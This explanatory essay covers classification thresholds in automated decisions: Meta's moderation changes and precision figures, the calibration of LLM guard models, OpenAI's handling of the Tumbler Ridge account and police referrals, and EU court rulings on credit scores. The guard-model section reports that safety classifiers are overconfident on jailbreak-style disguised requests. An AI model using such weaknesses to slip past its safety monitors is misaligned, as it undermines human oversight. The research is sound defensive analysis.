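A moderation classifier gives each post a score for each rule it might break, such as 0.97 for bullying. In a typical system, software removes any post that scores above a high threshold. For scores in a middle range, it sends the post to a human reviewer, shows it to fewer people, or both. Below that range, it does nothing. The thresholds can differ from rule to rule, because missing a death threat does more harm than missing an insult.

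Automatically removing a post is a verdict, and sending it to a reviewer defers one. Reduced distribution is harder to classify because the author loses part of the audience, often without knowing it, even though the company has not said that the post breaks a rule. Like charging every rodeo spectator half the ticket price, it imposes part of the penalty without a verdict. Doing nothing amounts to clearing the post provisionally, since a user can still report it.

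According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also uses language models to take some posts out of the review queue when the models rate them as highly unlikely to break any rule. Reviewers can then concentrate on posts whose likelihood of breaking a rule falls between a lower and an upper limit, as under Chow's rule.

### What Meta changed

In the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a return to free expression. Meta would keep using software to search for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For lesser violations, it would wait for a user to report the post. It would also raise the confidence required for removal and mostly stop showing posts to fewer people because of a prediction alone. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch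 less of the harmful content in exchange for wrongly removing fewer posts.

In December 2024 Meta removed millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes its action against large-scale spam.

To see how a higher threshold affects such an error rate, suppose a calibrated classifier has been removing every post that scores above 0.6.

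| Score | Posts | Break the rules | Don't break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 120 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier removes 1,000 posts and gets 150 wrong, an error rate of 15%, which is in the middle of Meta's range. If the company raises the threshold to 0.9, the classifier removes 600 posts and gets 30 wrong. Wrongful removals fall by 80%, but 280 posts that break the rules now stay up, more than two for every wrongful removal avoided. That may be a good trade for insults but a bad one for death threats. Reviewers could catch most of the 280, but only if the company pays enough of them to read all 400 posts that the classifier no longer removes.

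Waiting for user reports makes each flag more reliable, because reported posts are more likely to break a rule than posts in general. A higher base rate had the same effect for the imaginary cheating detector. But users can only report a post after seeing it, and they may never report a threat made in a group whose members all approve of it. Hostile users can also report innocent posts in bulk.

### Fewer mistakes, and fewer removals

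Meta reported that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Besides raising thresholds, it had switched off some error-prone systems, added signals to others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removal. By August, it had cut weekly mistakes by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

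These figures don't show that Meta's decisions became more accurate. A company that removed half as many posts with the same accuracy would also make half as many mistakes. Social Media Today raised this objection and pointed to a steep fall in Meta's action against bullying. Meta confirmed in its first-quarter report that removals fell across a range of policy areas. It also said it was restoring fewer posts after appeals, but users had fewer removals to appeal.

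Precision, also called positive predictive value, is a better measure because it is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The share of wrongful removals has more than halved since December 2024 if precision was then 80%, the low end of Meta's estimate, but has hardly changed if it was 90%.

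At a precision of 91%, about 90,000 of every million removals are wrong. Meta reported that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025, but that figure is low mainly because Meta removed less than 1% of posts. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

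Meta estimates precision by having people re-examine a sample of the posts it removed. Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). The measure covers most but not all enforcement actions, and the labellers can make mistakes. Because the sample contains only removed posts, it gives no information about harmful posts that stayed up. Precision can also rise when people post more content that breaks the rules, even if the software hasn't improved.

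### Violent content and bullying

Meta estimates how much it missed using prevalence, the share of all views that went to content that broke a given rule. A prevalence of 0.07% means seven views in every 10,000. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% in the last quarter of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in sharing in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more over the same period.

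| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher than in Q1 | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how staff labelled the samples |
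| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta described prevalence in the first quarter of 2025 as largely unchanged for most problem areas. Engadget put the exceptions in its headline, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Both descriptions are fair, since violent content rose by only two or three views in 10,000, but that was an increase of roughly 40%.

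By mid-2026 the figure was about three times what it had been before the change, but the higher threshold may explain only part of that. Meta changed how it labels samples in 2025, and in March 2026 it said that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. Wars and attacks also produce more violent footage. The best evidence that the higher threshold contributed to the increase is that Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its own efforts to reduce mistakes, an explanation it had little reason to invent.

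The evidence on bullying is weaker. Its prevalence on Facebook rose again in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta again cited the labelling changes. In later reports, Meta described prevalence as stable with some exceptions, and didn't list bullying among them. Because prevalence is an average over all views, it could also hide a large increase in abuse of a few people.

Prevalence also depends on what the rules forbid. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender, so some posts that would have counted as violations in December no longer did. Readers can't tell from prevalence before and after the change how much more of that material people saw.

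Outside groups have reported much larger increases. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. An AFP story in eNCA, *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), describes a steep rise in violent threats against members of Congress. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Meta has disputed at least one such claim. A simple comparison of two dates, whoever makes it, cannot show that Meta's changes caused an increase, because politics may have become angrier for other reasons.

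Meta could have separated these causes by keeping the old threshold for a random sample of posts, applying the new one to the rest, and having the same labellers judge both groups under the same rules. It could also publish how many of the posts scoring between the two thresholds broke a rule. The equivalent figure is also missing from the British dispute over face searches.

### The Oversight Board's criticism

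In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, published a response to the changes, *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The Board criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to assess whether reducing automated detection would have uneven consequences around the world, especially in countries with armed conflicts or other crises.

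The threshold formula supports the Board's concern. During a riot, a post calling for an attack can do far more harm than the same words in a quiet month, so the threshold for removing it should be lower. The Board had just ruled on three posts from the British riots of summer 2024, each advocating violence against immigrants and Muslims. Meta had left them up, and its emergency measures came too late. This happened before the January changes, while the software was still searching more widely.

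In the same batch of decisions, the Board described how Meta had wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a slur the artist had used self-referentially, which the rules allow. A higher threshold might have prevented that removal, but it would not have made the riot posts easier to catch.

### Bans for alleged child sexual exploitation

Meta did not relax its search for child sexual exploitation. During 2025, many users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for it. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans of various kinds, and over 36,000 signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. These numbers don't show how many bans were mistakes, because people whom Meta banned correctly may complain too.

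One of the users, a 21-year-old Texan whom the BBC calls Lucia, lost her account for just over two weeks. Meta did not tell her which post had broken the rules, so she could only guess that its software had reacted to a photo of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case with its press office.

A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing his ban. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and upheld the ban, so human review did not correct the mistake. At the end of July Meta restored his account and apologised, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about him.

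Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem. It did not comment to the BBC on the individual cases.

When Meta removes a post by mistake, it can usually repair most of the damage by restoring the post. These users had also been living with an accusation of child abuse, and some feared a visit from the police. Their fear had some basis, since Meta sent over 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the third quarter of 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes such reports to police. But a ban doesn't by itself mean that Meta reported the user.

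Missing a real case of child abuse is also terrible, so the ratio of harms doesn't clearly call for a higher threshold. The argument for a wide middle zone for human review is stronger. If a wrongful accusation and a miss each do 100 units of harm and a careful review does 1, Chow's limits are 0.01 and 0.99, and nearly every uncertain case should go to a person. Until someone has checked, Meta could hide the suspect post and stop the account from contacting children without telling the user that they have broken a rule on child exploitation.

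The volume of content makes human review expensive. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). But many such files are copies of known images, which software can match against a database with very little doubt. New images and ambiguous behaviour need a person to review them.

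In June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban, upholding a ban for violent threats against a journalist. The case drew more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concluded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process. The Board wanted human review to be prioritized for borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

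The Board also found that Meta has few penalties for Instagram users short of a permanent ban. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, but only stops them from broadcasting live. A temporary suspension would give Meta time to resolve a doubtful case. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the recommendations.

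Complaints continued in 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a case from a New York Times investigation. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. If the material was real, better image recognition would not have helped her, because the mistake was about who had posted it.

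Meta told the newspaper that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts. It has also said that people will oversee high-risk decisions such as appeals against account bans, according to a TechCrunch story summarised by daily.dev. We can't tell from its precision figures how often bans are wrong, because they measure content removals rather than account bans.

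### Whether language models give calibrated scores

A threshold can be taken at face value only if the scores are calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the calibration of nine open-source guard models on 12 public datasets. Guard models are language models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers.

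A guard model writes a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" and does not state a probability. Liu and colleagues took the model's internal scores for the two words and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then sorted the predictions into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

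ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. If a model is 95% confident on average in a group of predictions and 80% of them are right, that group has a gap of 15 percentage points.

None of the models did well. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for chatbots' answers, from MD-Judge. Researchers usually regard anything above 10% as poor. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%, including many that were wrong. If a system with a middle zone used these models, few cases would fall into that zone, and the confident mistakes would never reach a reviewer.

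Calibration also varied a lot with the material. The first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, had a calibration error of 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another. A threshold that works for one kind of content can therefore fail badly on another. WildGuard still classified requests well when people had disguised them to get past a chatbot's safeguards, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and catch rate) of 92.8%, but its calibration error on those requests was 34.9%.

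Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. One method, temperature scaling, divides a model's internal scores by a constant chosen using labelled examples. Dividing by 2 turns odds of 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1, which lowers the confidence from 99% to 91%. Temperature scaling worked better for chatbots' answers. For users' requests, they had more success with contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It estimates a model's general leaning towards one label and corrects for it.

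Temperature scaling brings confidence scores closer to the actual rate of correct predictions, but it doesn't change how posts rank by score. A platform that already sets its threshold by checking a labelled sample, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, would therefore remove the same posts with or without it. That platform needs fresh samples for each language and type of content, because the scores drift with both.

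Some newer guard models have a middle category. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025, labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides how to treat the controversial ones. This lets the operator handle doubtful cases separately, but the label doesn't give the probability that a text breaks the operator's own rules.

Guard models check conversations with chatbots, so these results are only indirect evidence about the language models that Meta uses on posts. Meta's published claims about its own models concern accuracy. It reported in 2025 that they had outperformed human reviewers in some policy areas, and according to the TechCrunch story, new systems cut error rates by over 60% in early tests. A model can make fewer mistakes than people and still be overconfident when it is wrong. Outsiders would need to know how often the models are wrong when they are "highly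 confident" to judge whether Meta can safely let them clear posts from the review queue.

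## OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account to police

OpenAI also runs automated checks on what its users write, and it can ban users and report them to the police. In June 2025 it banned a ChatGPT account for breaking its rules but told no one outside the company. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then six people at a school. The shooter then died by suicide, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Most of the people in the earlier cases suffered because someone acted on weak evidence, but the eight killings in Tumbler Ridge followed OpenAI's decision not to report a user.

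### From the flag to the attack

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence to explain why the company had not referred the account to police (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but the company did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

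OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag conversations. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it for closer review. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases in depth and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. People decide whether to notify the police, so this case differs from those in which AI agents report users unprompted.

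"Imminent" was a demanding test. The attack came about eight months after the June ban, so even a reviewer who felt sure the user would eventually attack someone might have decided that the danger was not yet imminent.

The ban also cut off OpenAI's best source of further evidence, because staff could no longer monitor that account for signs that the user's plans were becoming firmer. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary described no further inquiry into the user between the ban and the attack.

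### One set of chats, two decisions

It can be consistent to ban someone over violent conversations without calling the police, because the two decisions depend on different questions. Reviewers could tell whether a user broke OpenAI's rules by reading what the user wrote, but the chats may not reveal the intentions, weapons and circumstances that affect whether the user will attack someone.

A wrong referral also does more harm than a wrong ban. If OpenAI bans a user by mistake, the user loses an account and can appeal. A mistaken report to the police may bring armed officers to the user's door or put the user in a cell for weeks, and the police will have read conversations the user thought were private. If two actions prevent the same amount of harm when they are right, the cost-based threshold formula requires a higher probability for the one that does more harm when it is wrong.

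A referral can also prevent far more harm than a ban, which narrows the gap between their thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mass shooting does 10,000 units of harm. A ban would stop one attack in 100, preventing 100 units of harm on average, and a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm. Banning is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 1/101, or about 1%. A referral would stop three attacks in ten, preventing 3,000 units on average, and a wrongful referral does 100 units of harm, so its threshold is 100/3,100, or about 3%.

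With these figures, OpenAI should ban a user who has a 2% chance of planning an attack, but not report them to police. Although a wrongful referral is 100 times as bad as a wrongful ban, the referral threshold is only about three times as high as the ban threshold. The calculation supports separate thresholds for bans and referrals. It gives less support to a referral threshold as high as "credible and imminent planning", which suggests a probability well above 3%.

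### From target, means and timing to flexible criteria

OpenAI had changed its referral criteria by the time of O'Leary's letter. Several months earlier, it had asked experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to help refine them. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to police under the new criteria.

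A user who names a school, describes a gun and gives a date has supplied all three elements, and the police would know where to go, but someone who writes about shootings for weeks with growing anger may have supplied none of them. Requiring all three keeps false referrals rare but misses people who are vague or who hide their plans from the chatbot. It also makes reviews more consistent, because two reviewers will usually agree on whether a chat contains a date. With flexible criteria, the decision depends more on who reviews the chat, and outsiders will find it harder to check whether the company followed its own rules.

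O'Leary's statement is hard to weigh because everyone now knows what the user went on to do. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 file with those of other banned users who never hurt anyone, and have reviewers assess them all without knowing which was which. It would also show how many harmless people the new criteria would refer to the police. OpenAI has not published a comparison like this.

O'Leary also did not say whether staff reviewed old bans when the criteria changed. If the criteria changed before the attack, as "several months ago" suggests, such a review might have led OpenAI to refer this account to the police in time.

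### A rare event among 900 million users

Few of the people who write to a chatbot about violence will ever attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. The other figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose 90 of those users are planning a serious attack and their chats contain some sign of it. An automated detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. Reviewers then forward 90% of the flagged would-be attackers and 1% of the other flagged users to an in-depth investigation, which keeps 90% of the remaining would-be attackers and 10% of the others.

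| Stage | Attackers | Other users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 90 | 900 million | 0.00001% |
| After the automated flag | 81 | 90,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 73 | 900 | 7.5% |
| After in-depth investigation | 66 | 90 | 42% |

The detector is far better than most of those described so far, but it raises about 1,100 false flags for each correct one. If OpenAI reported every flag, the police would have 90,000 harmless people to investigate. Even after two rounds of human review, most of the remaining users are harmless, and the process has missed 24 of the 90 attackers.

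Real reviewers might do worse than this, because a dark short story or bitter joke that the software wrongly flagged may mislead them too. They can do better when they have other evidence, such as the user's behaviour over several months.

OpenAI need not be nearly certain that a user is an attacker before reporting them to police. After human review, the chance that a user is an attacker is 7.5%, which is above the 3% threshold in the earlier example. On those figures, OpenAI should report all 973 people at that stage, although more than nine in ten are harmless. If a wrongful referral does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold rises to 25%, and the company should report only the 156 who remain after the investigation. The right choice depends largely on how much harm a mistaken police visit does, and that varies with what the police do with the report.

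### The 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. The company credited these referrals with helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries were involved, or how many referrals it had made in any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the flexible criteria made.

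OpenAI reports far more users for child sexual exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images that they find. Such an image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a referral about violence usually involves a prediction.

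OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals help. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

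The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom and all contact with his son. The arrest took place around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

To judge OpenAI's referrals, outsiders would need to know how many the police found to be serious, and how many users went on to hurt someone after OpenAI considered reporting them and decided not to. OpenAI may not have the first figure, because police don't have to tell it what they found. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing either figure.

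### The lawsuits over a duty to warn

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California in April 2026, and thirty more followed on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts the province's suit as the 38th over the shooting in the same federal court. The province wants money for costs such as policing, mental health care and a new school, along with a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

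The province alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), this claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI admits that it banned the account and that the shooter got around the ban. O'Leary's letter, written before the province sued, attributes the decision not to contact the police to a lack of credible and imminent planning and does not mention any disagreement among staff.

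Both accounts could be partly true. Reviewers may have seen a credible risk and wanted to report it, while their managers decided that it was not imminent. The full chats would help settle this, but the province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist made some of them public in September, but a selection can't show how alarming the whole file would have looked to a reviewer with thousands of other files to read.

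No court has yet ruled on whether an AI company has a duty to warn the police about a user. OpenAI has not answered the substance of the victims' claims, and has asked the court to dismiss their suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. The province relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go. About two months later, he killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family. The California court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

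A chatbot company's position differs from the psychologist's in ways that could matter. The psychologist had met the patient, was professionally trained to assess him, and could identify the victim, while OpenAI had text from a stranger. But OpenAI also had a written record of what the user said, whereas a therapist has to rely on memory and notes.

The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If this claim succeeds, a company that never looks at its users' chats might be safer in court than one that looks and misjudges them. A law covering every chatbot company could avoid this. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds. Bill C-34, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot services to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a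 crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

### Privacy and people who stop seeking help

Critics of the bill expect it to produce too many reports. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues that AI companies would rationally choose to report when in doubt, which would harm their users' privacy and freedom of expression.

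The incentives support this prediction. A company may face dozens of lawsuits for failing to report a killer, but it may never hear again about a harmless user it reported, because the user might not find out where the police got their information. False referrals harm the user almost entirely, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for referral too low. Before the shooting, it may have had the opposite incentive, since referrals take staff time and could make customers feel watched.

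Reporting more users to the police could also make some people more dangerous. Many people have violent thoughts that frighten them and that they don't want to act on. If they expect a chatbot to call the police, they may keep those thoughts to themselves, or move to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody will notice if things get worse.

Judges have also disagreed about this for therapists. Justice William Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, thought that a duty to warn would drive patients away from treatment and so lead to more violence. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that had introduced such duties at different times, and estimated that mandatory ones increased homicides by about 5%. This is a single study, and the states may have differed in other ways that affected homicide. Talking to ChatGPT also differs from treatment, so referrals by OpenAI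 could have a much smaller effect. But they might still lead to some violence, so OpenAI can't assume that each extra referral makes people safer.

### What OpenAI could have done instead

OpenAI could have banned the account and kept the case open. A specialist in violent behaviour could have read the account's full history, and staff could have searched for new accounts by the same user and reviewed the file again after a month. These steps would have taken the company some time and done little harm to an innocent user beyond a further loss of privacy.

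OpenAI has since added other measures that don't involve the police. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, three months after the ban. Since July 2026, it has told parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Bill C-34 would require chatbots to direct users who express an intent to harm to crisis services, according to BDP's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*. Mistakes with these measures do little harm, so their thresholds can be low, but ending a chat doesn't reveal whether the user has a gun.

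The police may be able to find out more. They can look up gun licences and earlier calls to the same address, speak to relatives, and make a welfare check (a visit to see whether someone is safe). A referral is therefore a better example of deferral than handing a face match to a detective who only compares the same two photos again. A visit can still go badly, especially if officers arrive expecting to meet a killer.

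The wording of a referral could reduce that risk. OpenAI could send the relevant conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, and explain why it was worried, instead of giving a verdict such as "This user is planning a shooting." It could add that the user had named no target or date, if that was so, and that most people who write such things never attack anyone, and then ask for a welfare check. If this reduced the harm of a wrongful referral from 1,000 units to 100, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 25% to 3%, and OpenAI could justifiably report many more doubtful cases.

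A referral with caveats would work only if the police took the caveats seriously, but detectives have arrested people based on face matches that came with similar warnings. In Tumbler Ridge, a welfare check in June 2025 would have given police and doctors about eight months to act, though they might have found nothing that allowed them to.

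## The SCHUFA ruling on when a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, that it only reported a probability and left the decision to the lender.

### What Article 22 forbids

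Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

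The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing as a general ban, so a company can break it even if nobody has complained. But the word "solely" leaves obvious ways around the ban. A company can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends, or sell the software's output to another company that makes the final decision.

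### How a score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

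SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. This resembles the bare statistical evidence in the Blue Bus case, although a score can also reflect a person's own unpaid debts. The usual objection to such evidence is weaker here, because a lender has to predict the future and a refusal doesn't accuse the applicant of wrongdoing.

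The CJEU found that the score met all three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- It was a decision, because that term is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay.
- It came solely from automated processing, which nobody disputed.
- It affected OQ significantly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The last of these findings came from the Wiesbaden court, and the CJEU took it as given. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of how lenders used it. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one consideration among many.

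Whether SCHUFA breaks the law depends partly on what its customers do. It could tell lenders not to rely on the score alone, but this would probably not help if they kept refusing almost everyone with a low score. American police forces have had the same problem with face matches that they label as leads only.

### The gap between the agency and the lender

The CJEU was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under the rules on automated decisions to explain how it had scored OQ. The lender might have that duty, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If an employee at the lender had approved the refusal, the lender could have argued that Article 22 did not apply to it either.

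The CJEU treated the score as a decision, which put the duty to explain it on the company that has the information. The ruling also made the scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. The only likely exception was a German law on credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that law because it regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the law qualified. In November 2025, after the case returned, the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had not explained OQ's score well enough.

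### What "draws strongly" means in practice

The CJEU gave no figure for how much a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Refusing "almost all" applicants with low scores is clearly enough, but national courts have to decide the other cases.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court faced the question two weeks later, in a case about software for the public employment service. The software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they would get. Counsellors had the final say, and a lower court had thought this kept the software outside Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and sent the case back, because the lower court had not established how far the estimate would determine what counsellors did.

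Evidence from Poland suggests that a clerk's final say may mean little. Employment offices there also used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, and clerks could change the result. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed it in 0.58% of cases.

German courts have disagreed about whether SCHUFA owes damages for its automated scoring. In spring 2025, regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth awarded claimants €1,000 and €3,000. Other courts have rejected similar claims, often because the claimant could not show that a particular refusal depended on the score.

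It is hard to show that a bank draws strongly on the score, because a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove reliance. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, staff look only at the score. At the second, they form a view from payslips and existing debts before looking at the score. If SCHUFA had given the same applicants high scores by mistake, the first bank would have lent to them and the second would still have refused most of them. Only the first bank draws strongly on the score, but an applicant who sees only a refusal letter can't tell which kind of bank refused them.

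### The explanation owed to the person scored

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good.

In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. The dispute went to the CJEU, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Therefore, if the Austrian court confirmed that the agency's real assessment differed from the favourable result it had sent her, the agency also had to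 explain why.

The CJEU suggested that an agency might satisfy this duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, it could tell an applicant that she scored 74 when the operator required 80, and that she would have scored 83 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of six months. If the agency had the wrong moving date, she would know what to correct. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation does not satisfy the duty, because most people could not use either to challenge the result.

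But this kind of explanation doesn't show whether the score is reliable. She would also need to know how often people with a score of 74 fail to pay, and whether that rate still holds for people like her. The judgment does not discuss calibration. An agency could clearly explain a badly calibrated score that still leads operators to turn away thousands of reliable customers.

If an agency says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This lets someone outside the company check the calculation, but the process is slow. In this dispute, which was about a €10 phone plan, the judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court's first ruling.

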